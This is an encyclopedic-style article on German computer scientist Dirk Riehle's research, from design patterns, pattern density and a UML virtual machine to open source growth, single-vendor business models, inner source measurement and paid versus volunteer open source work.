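# Dirk Riehle: his career and his research on open source software

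## Background and early work on design patterns, 1994 to 2004

Dirk Riehle is a German computer scientist who has been professor for open source software at Friedrich-Alexander-Universität Erlangen-Nürnberg (FAU) since 2009. He writes in *About* that he had spent 15 years in the software industry before that, most recently as head of the open source research group at SAP Labs in Palo Alto, California. His most-read work is on how open source projects grow, how companies earn money from software they give away, and how large firms copy open source working methods. For roughly the first ten years of his research, though, he studied the design of object-oriented software.

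An open source licence lets anyone use software, modify it and pass it on, with or without changes, free of charge. Permissive licences, such as the MIT licence, allow a company to build the code into a closed product and keep its own changes secret. Copyleft licences, such as the GNU General Public License, require anyone who distributes a derivative to do so under the same terms. In inner source, developers in different departments of one organisation use and improve each other's code much as open source developers would, but the software stays proprietary.

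A design pattern is a named, reusable solution to a recurring problem in software design. The idea spread through *Design Patterns*, a catalogue of 23 such solutions by Erich Gamma, Richard Helm, Ralph Johnson and John Vlissides. One of them, Observer, notifies dependent parts of a program when another part changes, so that several charts in a spreadsheet, for example, can update when the numbers they share change. Riehle translated the book into German, and Addison-Wesley published his version in 1996 as *Entwurfsmuster*.

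### Education and employers

Riehle studied computer science at the University of Hamburg and finished in 1995 with a diploma thesis on patterns based on the "tools and materials" metaphor, an approach to interactive software that treats programs as tools people apply to materials such as documents. That year he also co-wrote a technical report on a programming framework for this metaphor for Ubilab, the research laboratory of the bank UBS in Zurich. He worked at Ubilab until the end of March 1999, according to the preface of his dissertation, *Framework Design*. He earned his doctorate at ETH Zurich under Thomas Gross. He settled the dissertation proposal in 1997 and finished writing in 1999, and the university dates the dissertation 2000.

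*Dirk Riehle Half-Page Biography* lists an unnamed Boston startup for 1999 to 2002. The address lines of Riehle's papers identify it as SKYVA International, a maker of supply-chain software, first in Cambridge and then in Medford, Massachusetts. After that came an MBA from Stanford, a startup in Berlin that provided online software to small businesses, and a move to SAP in 2006. The biography doesn't name the Berlin company or give a year for its founding or for the MBA. His papers do not fill the gap, since he published nothing in 2002 or 2004 and only one magazine article in 2003. His starting date at Ubilab is also missing. Counting back fifteen years from 2009 gives 1994, before he had his diploma.

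### Roles and classes

An object-oriented program consists of objects, which combine data with the operations that work on it. Programmers write classes as templates for these objects, so *Design Patterns* presents its solutions largely as class diagrams. In *Describing and Composing Patterns Using Role Diagrams* (1996), Riehle objected that class diagrams often mix up the solution with efficient ways of implementing it.

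The Observer pattern shows what he meant. It can be drawn as four classes: an abstract class Subject with operations for registering observers, an abstract class Observer with an operation for receiving news, and a concrete subclass of each. The pattern does not require all four, however. In Smalltalk, as Riehle, Brudermann and colleagues (2000) point out in *Pattern Density and Role Modeling of an Object Transport Service*, the single class Object provides both Subject and Observer. Both versions have the same two roles. One object acts as Subject, any number of others act as Observers, and the Subject notifies them when it changes.

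In role modelling, a role is the view that one object has of another for a particular purpose. A role model is the set of roles that together serve that purpose, along with the relationships between them. Riehle took the concept from the Norwegian computer scientist Trygve Reenskaug. Earlier proponents had treated role modelling as an alternative to classes. Riehle kept classes but redefined a class as the place where a designer combines several roles and works out how one object can fill them all.

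He later gave a full worked case. Riehle (2009), in *Design Pattern Density Defined*, took apart JUnit 3.8, a framework with which Java programmers test their code piece by piece. Its class TestResult has 18 operations, and in a class diagram they form one undifferentiated list. Sorted by role, the list breaks up:

- Nine operations create the result object and record and report errors and failures.
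- Two let a user stop a test run.
- Three manage the listeners that want to follow the tests. Here TestResult is the Subject of an Observer pattern.
- Four carry out the run, and through them TestResult takes part in a Command pattern, which packages a request as an object.

TestResult has two more roles in which it only calls other objects and offers no operations itself. One belongs to an Adapter pattern, which fits one interface to another. TestResult therefore fills six roles in total, and a programmer who only wants to add a listener can ignore five of them.

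### From single patterns to frameworks

If a pattern is a set of roles, combining patterns means assigning several roles to the same class. *Composite Design Patterns* (Riehle, 1997) treats such a combination as a pattern in its own right if it recurs across designs and the roles that meet in one object yield something together that they do not yield separately. One of the paper's examples is Model-View-Controller, an old scheme for separating a program's data from its display and from the handling of user input. It contains the Observer pattern because the display has to change when the data changes.

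Riehle's work on composite patterns was closely related to frameworks. A framework is a set of cooperating classes that other developers complete for their own application. They must know what the framework requires of their code, but a class diagram leaves much of this implicit. Riehle addressed this problem in a 1998 conference paper with Gross, and then at length in his dissertation, with the free role type, a role that the framework defines and leaves for outside code to fill. For example, the transport service that Riehle and colleagues described copies objects from one running process to another, and a program must register and play the Observer role to be notified of new arrivals. A developer who reads the definition of that role knows what to supply without studying the rest of the service.

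Riehle claimed that role modelling makes frameworks easier to design, learn and use. He divided this into nine claims, one for each pairing of these three activities with three problems: complicated classes, complicated collaboration between objects, and unclear demands on the framework's users. His evidence is three case studies. The first, Geo, was a distributed system from Ubilab, and according to *Chapter 6* of his dissertation he ran the project with his colleague Kai-Uwe Mätzel. The second, KMU Desktop, was a framework used to build tools for assessing financial risk, and the dissertation follows its redesign. The third, JHotDraw, was an existing framework for graphical editors whose design had a good reputation, and he documented it anew. He did not run trials comparing developers who used role models with developers who did not. The cases make it plausible that role models expose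 structure that class diagrams hide, but they don't show how much time this saves.

### Pattern density

The transport service had 12 classes in its design diagram and 19 applications of patterns. Its central class alone took eight roles from the patterns that Riehle and colleagues discussed, two of them from separate uses of Observer. Towards client programs it was the Subject, and it told them when objects arrived. Towards the component that handled the raw connection it was the Observer, and waited for data. A plain class diagram reduces both relationships to lines that mean "uses". Two further patterns in the design, Product Trader and Serializer, were ones that Riehle and co-authors had themselves written up for *Pattern Languages of Program Design 3* (1998), a collection he edited with Robert Martin and Frank Buschmann. (Much later, in Erlangen, he worked on a research method for discovering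 patterns.)

In 2000 "pattern density" was still a loose expression for designs with more pattern instances than classes. Kent Beck and Erich Gamma, who wrote JUnit, had used it too, and held that pictures of mature designs show such density. Riehle put the belief to the readers of his blog, in *Design Pattern Density and Design Maturity*, and asked experts whether they agreed. Then, in the 2009 paper, he turned it into a number. The unit of counting is the collaboration, his later name for a role model, and each collaboration serves exactly one purpose:

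density = collaborations that are pattern instances ÷ all collaborations

To calculate design pattern density, an analyst assigns every operation of a framework to a collaboration, decides whether each collaboration is an instance of a known pattern, and divides. Riehle did this for JUnit and the three frameworks from his dissertation.

| Framework | Part counted | Pattern instances / collaborations | Density | Riehle's maturity rating (1–3) |
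|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo | interface architecture | 20 / 34 | 59% | 2 |
| KMU Desktop | interface architecture | 12 / 20 | 60% | 2 |
| JHotDraw | interface architecture | 20 / 28 | 71% | 3 |
| JUnit 3.8 | complete design | 9 / 19 | 47% | 3 |

Users of a framework first encounter its interface architecture. Implementation classes add many collaborations that follow no pattern, so JUnit's lower pattern density is not evidence against the idea. Among the three comparable frameworks, the most mature has the highest density. But Riehle assigned the maturity ratings himself and rated none of the four frameworks as new, so there is no young or clumsy design for comparison. He called the sample too small for statistical conclusions and presented his claims about maturity as hypotheses for others to test.

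Riehle's main hypothesis was that each framework has its own fixed point, a pattern density that it approaches from below as it matures. A density far below the fixed point would indicate an early stage, while one above it would suggest over-engineering, as when developers who have just discovered patterns apply them everywhere. A density of 60% might therefore be low for one framework and excessive for another, and an analyst cannot tell which without an estimate of the fixed point. Riehle proposed to find out by following frameworks through many versions, for which open source now offered ample material. He guessed that interface architectures would average about 70%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points.

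He also suggested that density measures how much patterns help a newcomer. JUnit, with a density of 47%, would take 23.5% less time to learn, assuming that patterns halve the time a developer needs to learn the parts they cover.

A more practical difficulty is deciding what counts as a pattern. Riehle acknowledged that this can be subjective, and his own JUnit analysis is an example. In the text he names three of TestResult's six collaborations as pattern instances, but in his tally of all 19 collaborations he also counts a fourth, as a "Collecting Parameter". Without that one, the pattern density drops to 42%. If only patterns from the *Design Patterns* catalogue count, it is 37%. Given differences this large, the gap between Geo's 59% and KMU Desktop's 60% is meaningless, and a second analyst would need to confirm even the gap to JHotDraw.

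Denier and Cointe observe in *Understanding Design Patterns Density with Aspects*, a case study of JHotDraw, that a program dense with patterns is easy to extend in the directions the patterns allow but hard to change in other ways. Pattern density gives a fair idea of how much of a design a reader who knows the patterns will recognise, but it does not measure whether the design suits its task or runs correctly.

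### The UML virtual machine

At SKYVA, Riehle worked on a way to run design models. The Unified Modeling Language (UML) is the standard notation for drawing software designs. Tools of the time could turn these drawings into program code, but after every change to the model someone had to generate the code again, compile it, shut down the old system, install the new one and start it. Riehle, Fraleigh and colleagues (2001) wrote in *The Architecture of a UML Virtual Machine* that this took anywhere from minutes to hours. Their alternative was a program that interprets the model directly, without generating code.

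Their example is a bank. The model contains a class CheckingAccount, and the running system contains individual accounts, such as number 12345. In the virtual machine, CheckingAccount is itself an object in memory, and account 12345 has a link to it. Whenever the machine handles the account, it follows the link to determine which data the account may hold and how it should behave. If a developer adds an overdraft limit to CheckingAccount, the limit is part of the definition the next time the machine follows the link, and nothing has to be restarted. They call this property causal connection, meaning that the lower level conforms to the level above and a change above brings about the corresponding change below. The arrangement repeats one level up, where CheckingAccount has a link to an object that represents UML's own concept of a class, so developers can inspect and extend UML itself as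 data.

Behaviour was much harder than structure. The machine could interpret UML's state charts, which describe how an object moves between states in response to events, but programmers still had to write a significant amount of Java by hand for the remaining detail. Riehle and his colleagues named this as their biggest unsolved problem. In *The Road to UML Virtual Machines* (2001), Riehle conceded that building the machine had required shortcuts and restrictions on what it could execute.

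Two earlier systems of this type at UBS had used a simpler notation than UML, and the bank ran one of them in production to manage corporate loans. SKYVA built the UML version into its main product, where customers used it to try out models. For high-volume production, the product went back to generated code. The interpreter was therefore useful for experimenting, but the paper does not measure how much faster it made this work.

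Riehle's profile on the ESEC/FSE 2023 conference website describes him as lead architect of the first UML virtual machine. In their paper, Riehle and his co-authors claimed only that, to their knowledge, nobody had yet combined a modelling language, a virtual machine and an architecture in which the language is itself data. They noted that the company Kennedy Carter already sold a tool that simulated UML models. The UML Virtual Machine Project (2002) set out to build its own machine based on Riehle's paper, and its developers also identified the accurate specification of behaviour as the problem they still had to solve.

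## Research at SAP Labs: how open source grows and how companies earn from it, 2006 to 2009

Riehle was chief technology officer of his Berlin startup, Bayave GmbH, according to *Single-Vendor Open Source Firms* (Riehle, 2019). He must have co-founded it between leaving SKYVA in 2002 and joining SAP in 2006. Riehle mentions in his biography that Bayave made strategic use of open source, so he knew the subject as a businessman before he studied it. At SAP he was principal investigator for research on open source and web applications.

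SAP sells proprietary business applications, and its interest in open source was practical. Software vendors had begun to embed open source components in their products and needed to know how much more open source to expect. Some open source projects had also grown as large as the biggest commercial ones while using quite different processes. In *The Comment Density of Open Source Software Code*, Arafat and Riehle (2009) said their research goal was to understand these processes and transfer suitable practices to companies. SAP itself was late to participate, announcing only in October 2009 that it would start contributing to several Apache Software Foundation projects (SAP, 2009). It held its first internal open source summit a month later.

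### Measuring open source

Companies keep their code repositories closed, but anyone can read those of open source projects. Ohloh, an analytics firm, had been collecting data from them since 2005, down to individual commits (recorded changes to the source code). Riehle's group based three studies on Ohloh's database.

In *The Total Growth of Open Source*, Deshpande and Riehle (2008) measured how fast open source as a whole was growing. Earlier researchers had mostly followed individual projects and found linear or quadratic growth. Deshpande and Riehle totaled the lines of source code, excluding blank lines and comments, in 5,122 active and popular projects from January 1995 to December 2006. Ohloh had chosen the projects by the number of web links to their sites.

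Copied code complicated the count, because a developer who pastes in an existing library adds thousands of lines without writing any. The researchers therefore calculated everything twice, once with all commits and once without those that added more than 3,060 lines, a cut-off equal to the average plus three standard deviations. They treated the two results as upper and lower bounds.

An exponential curve fitted best in both cases. Such a curve has a constant doubling time D, so after t months the total is 2^(t/D) times its starting value. The last two columns below are calculated from the doubling times.

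| Quantity | Doubling time | Growth in one year | Multiple after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code, all commits | 12.5 months | 95% | 776 |
| Source code, without very large commits | 14.9 months | 75% | 266 |
| Number of projects | 13.9 months | 82% | 397 |

Individual projects do not usually grow exponentially, so Deshpande and Riehle expected the total amount of open source code to grow mainly because the number of projects was increasing. The number of projects did double at about the same pace as the total code.

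The figures describe the years up to 2006 and are a poor basis for forecasts. The two doubling times for code differ by 2.4 months, which leads to a nearly threefold difference in projected growth after ten years. The sample also exaggerates growth because Ohloh picked projects that were popular when it built its database, so the early part of the curve omits programs that people used in the 1990s and later abandoned. Deshpande and Riehle mention such programs but do not correct for them.

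With Riehle's encouragement, Dorner, Capraro and colleagues repeated the measurement in *A Replication Study on Measuring the Growth of Open Source* (2020), using 172,833 projects from the same database, by then called Open Hub. They confirmed exponential growth until about 2009. Monthly additions of code, commits and active contributors then peaked in 2013, and by the end of 2020 new code had fallen back to its 2005 level. Since these are monthly additions, the total may still have been rising, but in this data it had long stopped doubling every 14 months.

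It is less clear whether open source itself slowed down. Open Hub had no activity data for about half the projects it listed, and Dorner and colleagues could not explain a sharp drop in new projects in 2011. Their outlier filter also caught the largest projects, including Linux and Kubernetes. They cite a study of the Software Heritage archive that found exponential growth over more than 40 years, although the archive holds all kinds of public code, with many duplicates.

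Deshpande and Riehle found that the number of commits per week rose exponentially while their average size hardly changed, so the growth in code came from more commits rather than bigger ones. Arafat and Riehle (2009) then examined commit sizes in *The Commit Size Distribution of Open Source Software*, using 8.3 million commits from 9,363 projects. They defined size as the number of source lines that a developer added, removed or changed. Ohloh's data recorded a changed line as one removal plus one addition, so a commit recorded as four lines added and three removed could have a true size anywhere from four to seven. They estimated the likely size from a subset of the data.

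Most commits were small, with 83.54% having 100 lines or fewer and 12.13% having only one. Arafat and Riehle treated a commit of up to 100 lines as one focused piece of work, a commit of 101 to 10,000 lines as a bundle of earlier work, and anything larger as a library import or a repository reorganisation. They acknowledged that they had set these limits mostly by observation and intuition.

They also concluded that commit sizes follow a power law, in which the number of commits of size x is proportional to x^(−k). They estimated k at 1.86 over the whole range, which makes commits of twice the size a little over a quarter as common. But when they fitted the small, middle and largest commits separately, they got 1.13, 1.87 and 2.37. A true power law has the same exponent throughout, so the single curve is only a rough approximation, though small commits dominate either way. Riehle, Kolassa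 and Salim (2014), in *Developer Belief vs. Reality*, later found that people who build software development tools misjudged commit sizes by more than a factor of ten.

Arafat and Riehle studied comments, the notes programmers leave in code for human readers, in 5,229 open source projects. They included only projects that were at least two years old and whose activity had not fallen below 60% of the previous year's. On average, 19% of the lines were comments, regardless of the size of the code or the team. This share fell slightly as projects aged. Riehle added in *How open source comments (by programming language)* that it also varied between languages. The count doesn't distinguish automatically generated stubs from careful explanations, and because the study excluded dead projects, it can't show whether commenting helps a project survive.

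### Who gains from free software

In April 2007 Riehle published an economic argument in the magazine *Computer* about why companies pay people to work on software they then give away. He expected system integrators to gain most. These firms combine hardware, software and services into one system and sell it for a single price. Suppose that price is €1 million, of which €200,000 goes to a database vendor. An integrator that switches to a free database can keep much of the €200,000, since the customer cares about the whole system and rivals cannot easily take over a complex project. Its costs are also lower, so it can accept customers with smaller budgets.

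Writing the first copy of a program is expensive and further copies cost almost nothing, so a leading proprietary vendor can charge well above its costs while challengers hesitate to make the same investment. If a community owns the program, any company can sell support for it, and competition pushes the price down towards cost plus a markup. Integrators therefore have a reason to back free alternatives. A vendor stuck behind the market leader does too, and may do better by releasing its product as open source than by competing for niches. Riehle concluded that even the leader should consider opening its product before someone else did. SAP, a leader in business applications, kept its main products proprietary.

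For developers he expected mixed results. Knowledge of an open source program is useful to many employers, which makes it easier to change jobs but also easier to be replaced. Committers, the developers with the right to accept changes into a project, are in the strongest position. They get problems fixed quickly and are well known to users, and Riehle cited research by Il-Horn Hann and colleagues in which the pay of Apache contributors rose with their rank. It follows that existing committers have a financial reason to keep their group small. The trade press took an interest in this part of the argument, as in Linux Today's *Will Open Source Developers be Well Paid?*

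Bernstein (2008), in *Economic Motivation of Open Source Developers*, praised the analysis but suspected it might be mistaken, and saw no way to be sure. The criticism is fair, because Riehle reasoned from cost and demand curves and, apart from the salary research, offered little evidence that could have proved him wrong.

### The single-vendor model

In 2007, Riehle expected integrators to put the same pressure on companies such as MySQL, which owned their open source products outright, as on proprietary vendors. His 2009 conference paper, *The Single-Vendor Commercial Open Source Business Model*, explained how such companies nevertheless earned money. A journal republished the paper in 2012.

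A hypothetical company, Tallyhouse, writes software for running warehouses and publishes it under the AGPL, a strict copyleft licence that also covers modified versions offered over a network. A warehouse manager at a freight company downloads it, as do colleagues at three other sites. None of them needs a budget or a salesperson, and when they get stuck, other users help them in Tallyhouse's forum. Tallyhouse notices four email addresses from the same company and calls. By now the freight company's IT department wants a single contract with guaranteed support. When it compares suppliers, only Tallyhouse's product is already running in the company's warehouses and has employees there who will speak up for it.

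Most users never become paying customers. Riehle puts the usual conversion rate at 0.5 to 2%, so if 20,000 companies install the program, Tallyhouse can expect 100 to 400 customers. At €15,000 each, they would bring in €1.5 million to €6 million a year. The company can afford to have so many non-paying users only because they mostly help each other.

Some customers pay for the licence itself. A manufacturer of warehouse robots may want to ship Tallyhouse's code inside a closed product, which the AGPL does not allow. Tallyhouse can sell the manufacturer a commercial licence for the same code. Offering a program under both an open source and a commercial licence is called dual licensing. Tallyhouse might also keep some features, such as reports across several sites, for paying customers only, which is called open core. A competitor may also use the public code, but it must publish its improvements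 if it distributes an improved version, and it cannot sell a closed version.

This depends on who holds the rights. If a user contributes a module for reading barcodes under the AGPL, she still owns the copyright, so Tallyhouse may include the module in the free version but not in the one it sells to the robot manufacturer. It would have to get her permission, rewrite the module or leave it out, and after a hundred such contributions it could no longer change the licence on its own. Tallyhouse can prevent this by having her sign a contributor license agreement (CLA), which gives it the rights it needs over her work. Many vendors demand the full copyright, but Riehle agrees with the open source executive Larry Augustin that the right to relicense is enough.

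Riehle based this account on interviews and talks by people who ran such companies, and on his own observation of the market. The conversion rate, for example, came from a private communication. Augustin supplied a cost comparison in which the software company Salesforce spent six times as much on sales and marketing as on research and development, while a hypothetical open source competitor had a ratio of 0.6. The paper explains well how the model is meant to work, but it cannot show how often the model succeeds, because Riehle did not compare successful companies with failed ones.

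Riehle (2020), in *Single-Vendor Open Source Firms (and Their Intellectual Property Strategies)*, kept the model and pointed to several companies worth more than $1 billion. He also described the model as vulnerable to large cloud providers, which had begun to sell vendors' programs as services of their own. Some vendors responded by giving up open source licences.

Few outsiders write code for these products. *Value Capture Dynamics in Open Source* (Foster and Germonprez, 2026), an article in the magazine column that Riehle edits, reports that most contributors to the search engine Elasticsearch worked for its vendor, Elastic. Almost all contributors to Terraform, a tool for setting up computing infrastructure, worked for HashiCorp. The database Redis, however, had many outside contributors. In 2007, Riehle had given a reason why outsiders rarely contribute: a developer gains little from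 investing in a project in which one company appoints the committers. In *The Future of the Open Source Definition* (2023), he added that developers dislike signing over their rights.

He answers that vendors want people who try new versions, report faults, suggest features and recommend the product, and do not count on them for code, though the occasional good contributor may become an employee. This is a convincing account of how the vendor earns money, but it offers less to users, who may find few developers outside the company who know the code if the vendor changes its terms. Foster and Germonprez suggest that organisations worried about this avoid projects that require a CLA.

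### SAP's internal forge

The group also tried out open source practices inside SAP. The company set up a software forge for its employees, which is a web platform that brings together a project's code, bug reports and discussions. The slides for *Bringing Wikipedia to Work* (2008) refer to Hewlett-Packard's earlier experience with this approach and name two problems it was supposed to solve: departments in a large company often don't know what the others are doing, and frequent reorganisations destroy what the company has learned.

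*Open Collaboration within Corporations Using Software Forges* (Riehle, Ellenberger and colleagues, 2009) describes a project that followed the development model of Linux. Over time, several product groups contributed to it without a company-wide plan. Riehle and colleagues report that the project benefited significantly from being on the forge. They were SAP employees writing about a success. A single project can show that developers will cooperate across departments without orders from management, but not how often they will or how much the company saves. Riehle's later group in Erlangen developed ways to measure such collaboration.

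### Wikis

Riehle calls the way people work on open source projects open collaboration. Anyone may take part, and participants decide matters on the merits of the arguments and set their own processes. Wikis, websites that their readers can edit, work similarly, and his interest in them predates his time at SAP. In 2005 he founded the International Symposium on Wikis, or WikiSym, and edited its first proceedings. The conference later widened its subject and became the International Symposium on Open Collaboration, or OpenSym.

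At SAP, Riehle worked on making wikis compatible with one another. Each wiki program had its own markup, the symbols that authors type to produce headings, links or bold text, so people had to learn a new one when they moved to another wiki. Wiki Creole was an attempt at a common markup. In 2007 and 2008 Riehle, Martin Junghans and colleagues published a formal grammar for it, a set of exact rules for breaking a page into its parts, so that different programs could read the same page the same way. They also designed a format for exchanging pages between wikis.

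Wikipedia's own markup, Wikitext, was a harder case. In Erlangen, Riehle's doctoral student Hannes Dohrn wrote a parser for it called Sweble, which turns an article into a structure that other programs can search and change. Dohrn and Riehle presented it at WikiSym in 2011 and released it as open source. Google supported the work with $50,000.

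## The professorship in Erlangen: inner source, paid work and foundations, since 2009

Riehle left SAP and took up the professorship at FAU on 1 September 2009. In *Life of a Professor*, a category of his blog, he described the post as a free professorship, one not tied to a chair. He put his time in the technology industry at 12 years at that point, while his later biographies give 15. He still holds the post. FAU's staff page, *Prof. Dr. Dirk Riehle*, lists his publications up to 2026, and the university's research database lists 130 publications and 49 research grants for the professorship.

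His Open Source Research Group works on software engineering, particularly open source. FAU's *Research* lists three main projects, which German federal ministries and the German Research Foundation have funded. JValue develops tools for working with open data. MecoIS measures inner source. QDAcity supports qualitative data analysis, in which researchers label passages in interviews and documents and build a theory from the labels.

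Companies take part in teaching through the AMOS Project, the group's main course. A company brings an idea and a list of requirements, and a team of seven or eight students has three months to turn them into open source software, with a new release every week. According to FAU's *The AMOS Project*, some companies have sponsored more than ten projects. Riehle requires that the students, the university and any outside partner share in the results.

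Riehle is chief executive of Bayave, his old Berlin startup, which is now a training and consulting firm. QDAcity has become a startup as well as a research project. EDITIVE, which also came out of his research, makes office collaboration software. An older biography lists him as its chief scientist, but his current one mentions only Bayave. He advises companies on inner source, among other subjects, so he has a commercial interest in a practice he also studies.

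### Why inner source is hard to introduce

After the SAP forge, Riehle's group helped several other organisations adopt inner source, but many of them could not reproduce the published success stories. In *Inner Source in Platform-Based Product Engineering* (2016), Riehle, Capraro and colleagues looked for the reasons at three large companies, one making business software, one health-care software and one software for telecommunications carriers. They held 21 interviews in 2012 and 2013 and studied internal documents.

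All three companies organised product development in the same way. A business unit sold several products built on a platform, a collection of shared components. Each product had its own unit, a profit centre responsible for its revenue. The platform belonged to a separate organisation, a cost centre that the product units paid for jointly.

This arrangement left the platform short of developers, because managers find it easier to justify hiring someone who will bring in money than someone who will save it. The platform organisation missed deadlines, and the product units then missed theirs or wrote their own workarounds. Each unit also insisted that its features mattered most, so the platform organisation had to set priorities even though it was furthest from the customers. Developers in different units rarely talked, so the platform team misunderstood what the products needed. One of its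 developers admitted that not much had worked when the team first delivered a component.

One company considered turning the platform into a profit centre. On his blog, Riehle doubted that such a specialised platform would find much of a market, and thought the product units might object to a new competitor. Another option was inner source, which would let a product unit write a feature it needed and contribute it to the platform. One manager said his unit sometimes waited a year for a feature. Interviewees also hoped inner source would bring more say over priorities, more code reuse and faster bug fixes.

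They met resistance from the people who would have to do the work. Some developers disliked making mistakes in front of the whole company. Others feared that a single contribution would leave them responsible for maintaining the component. Managers of product units worried about missing their own targets while their staff improved the shared platform, and one software architect expected these managers to keep their good developers and lend out the weak ones. Riehle and colleagues compare this to a tragedy of the commons, since everyone wants to use the platform but some won't let their developers contribute. Some people also mistakenly feared that uncontrolled contributions would ruin the code. Inner source lets everyone read the code, but only a few people can approve changes.

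Riehle and his co-authors recommended more structure than the SAP forge had needed. Any employee could propose a shared component in public, a council of architects would regularly choose among the proposals, and the affected units would supply the developers. An internal "inner source foundation" would coach the projects. They hypothesised that such a programme could replace the platform organisation.

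The study has better evidence for the problems it describes than for its proposed solution. Interviewees described problems they faced in their own work, and by the third company the researchers were learning little new. But most of the benefits were only expected, and at publication it was too early to tell whether the recommendations had helped. The companies had also chosen inner source before the researchers arrived, so the study can't show whether a better-staffed platform team would have solved the same problems. The developers in the study worked in one place and shared a culture, and a company spread over several continents may face other difficulties.

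### Patch-flow

In *Inner Source Definition, Benefits, and Challenges*, Capraro and Riehle (2017) analysed 43 publications to identify the elements of inner source, classify known programmes and projects, and model the benefits and challenges. Most of this literature was qualitative. Companies that published numbers usually counted their inner source projects or the developers involved, and such counts do not show who writes code for whom.

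*The Patch-Flow Method for Measuring Inner Source Collaboration* (Capraro, Dorner and Riehle, 2018) defines a patch as a code change by a developer from outside the unit that owns the software, and patch-flow as the flow of such patches across boundaries within the organisation.

Suppose that a company's billing department owns an invoice component and its shipping department owns an address-checking component. In one month the invoice component receives 40 changes, 30 from billing and 10 from shipping. The address component receives 20, 15 from shipping and 5 from billing. Ten patches have therefore flowed from shipping to billing and five from billing to shipping, so 15 of the 60 changes, or 25%, came from outside the department that owns the component.

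Large companies have nested units, so the method also records which organizational boundaries a patch crosses. An analyst looks for the smallest unit that contains both the patch's author and the component. If the author and the component's owner are in different teams of the billing department, the patch crosses only a team boundary. A patch from shipping to billing crosses both a team and a department boundary.

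To apply the method, an analyst extracts the changes from the code repository, matches each one to a component and an author, and assigns both to their place in the organisation. The last step caused the most trouble when the researchers tried the method at an unnamed company with well over 10,000 developers. The company's staff directory did not list project teams, so a manager had to write down the structure by hand. For privacy reasons, an employee of the company looked up the authors.

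The study covered 18 components for testing software from April 2015 to June 2016. All were open to every developer in the company and belonged to one of its segments, which are practically companies of their own. The shares below overlap because a patch between two segments also crosses every smaller boundary.

| Boundary | Share of 2,194 code contributions that crossed it |
|---|---|
| Teams (5 to 15 developers) | 47.9% |
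| Units with different products | 42.4% |
| Fourth-level units | 37.4% |
| Third-level units | 18.5% |
| Business units | 0.4% |
| Segments | 0.4% |

Nearly half of the contributions came from outside the owning team, in a company that mostly used traditional, plan-driven development. Only 0.4% came from other business units, which is about nine contributions in 15 months, all from another segment. Open code was evidently not enough to get business units to work together, though test tools from a single segment may not be what other units needed most.

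The 47.9% figure calls for some caution. Half of the 18 projects were practically inactive, with fewer than twenty contributions each. One of the busiest projects received all its code from outside the team that officially owned it, and a single other team wrote 90.1% of that code. Without this project, the share of contributions that crossed team boundaries falls below 43%. Capraro and colleagues warned that a high patch-flow can be a sign of misplaced ownership. They also left out 827 contributions that they could not match to a project, a large number compared with the 2,194 they kept.

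The method ignores bug reports, reviews and discussions, on the assumption that most of these eventually lead to code. It also counts a corrected typo and a new feature as one patch each. Employees nevertheless found the results useful. At a workshop, they cited the number of outside contributions as a reason to give active projects more than one committer. In his dissertation under Riehle, *Measuring Inner Source Collaboration*, Capraro (2020) extended the measurements to three industry cases.

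### What a contribution costs

If developers at a company's German subsidiary improve a component that belongs to a subsidiary in another country, tax rules normally require the German subsidiary to charge for the work. Otherwise the company could shift profits to wherever taxes are lowest. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) suggests the cost plus method, in which the supplier charges its costs plus a markup. For 20 hours of work at €80 an hour and a markup of 5%, the charge would be €1,680.

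Companies have calculated such costs from the budgets of whole departments. This works when one department supplies another with a finished product, but not for inner source, which consists of many small contributions by people who mainly do other work. Time sheets could record this work if developers kept them accurately. In *Calculating the Costs of Inner Source Collaboration by Computing the Time Worked*, Buchner and Riehle (2022) proposed using repository data to estimate the time spent on each commit.

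Their method sorts commits by the time since the previous one, with limits that include 360 and 720 minutes, according to a summary on AcaWiki, a wiki about research papers. If a developer commits at 10:00 and again at noon, two hours is a sensible first guess for how long the second change took. If the next commit comes the following morning, the gap includes an evening and a night's sleep. Even the two hours may include a meeting or work on another project, and a developer can spend a day thinking about a problem before changing a line.

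Buchner and Riehle applied the method to data from a large multinational and asked the company and the German Ministry of Finance for feedback. Such feedback helps show whether companies and tax officials would accept the calculation. Testing its accuracy would require comparing the estimates with the hours developers are known to have worked.

Inner source disrupts other business processes besides taxation. In a literature review, *The Business Impact of Inner Source and How to Quantify It*, Buchner and Riehle (2023) found that companies also need new processes for building communities among their developers. They judged the existing measurement tools insufficient for managing inner source. Hirsch and Riehle (2022) used literature and interviews to develop two models of management accounting, which provides the figures managers use to run a company. The models are meant to help managers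 monitor inner source projects and decide whether to continue them.

The value of a contribution is harder to measure than its cost, because a one-line correction may prevent an expensive failure and a thousand lines may duplicate something the company already has. To calculate what inner source saves, a company would also have to know what it would have spent without it, which it can't learn by counting patches or hours.

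### Paid and volunteer work

Riehle had already used the timing of commits to study open source itself. In *Paid vs. Volunteer Work in Open Source* (2014), Riehle, Riemer and colleagues estimated how much of it was paid work. Repositories rarely record who employs a developer, but they record when each commit was made, so the researchers counted commits made between 9am and 5pm from Monday to Friday as paid work and all others as volunteer work. They applied this rule to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and to more than 5,000 other active projects.

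About half of all work fell within office hours, and had done so for many years. Many small projects appeared to be entirely paid, while larger ones combined paid and volunteer work. Riehle and colleagues suggested that the ratio of volunteer to paid work could indicate how healthy a project is.

Office hours make up 40 of the 168 hours in a week, or 24%, so half of all commits is about twice what an even spread would produce. If commits were spread evenly over 16 waking hours a day, 36% would fall in office hours. The working week clearly affects when open source developers commit code, but the comparison shows that we can infer little from the time of any single commit.

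In *Paid vs Volunteer*, the slides for his conference talk, Riehle (2014) called the result a lower bound, presumably because employees also work in the evening. But students, freelancers and people between jobs can volunteer during office hours, so the figure is a lower bound only if they make fewer commits in those hours than employees make outside them. Riehle also acknowledged in the slides that the definition of working time is Western. When his group repeated the analysis for Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting platform, the work again split roughly in half. In *Paid vs. volunteer open source work in China (developers) 2 / 3*, Riehle reported that the data on individual developers was less conclusive.

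*How Are Paid and Volunteer Open Source Developers Different?* (2024), a study of the programming language Rust, calls the rule a heuristic and notes that telling paid developers from volunteers is still difficult. Searching for each developer's employer is more reliable but too slow for thousands of people.

### Why competitors share software

Companies that pay for open source often pay for code that their competitors also use. In *The Economic Case for Open Source Foundations*, published in *Computer* in 2010, Riehle wrote about the foundations that make this possible. These non-profit organisations hold and govern projects for several parties. They give members some protection against a single vendor changing the terms, so members can build on shared code with less risk.

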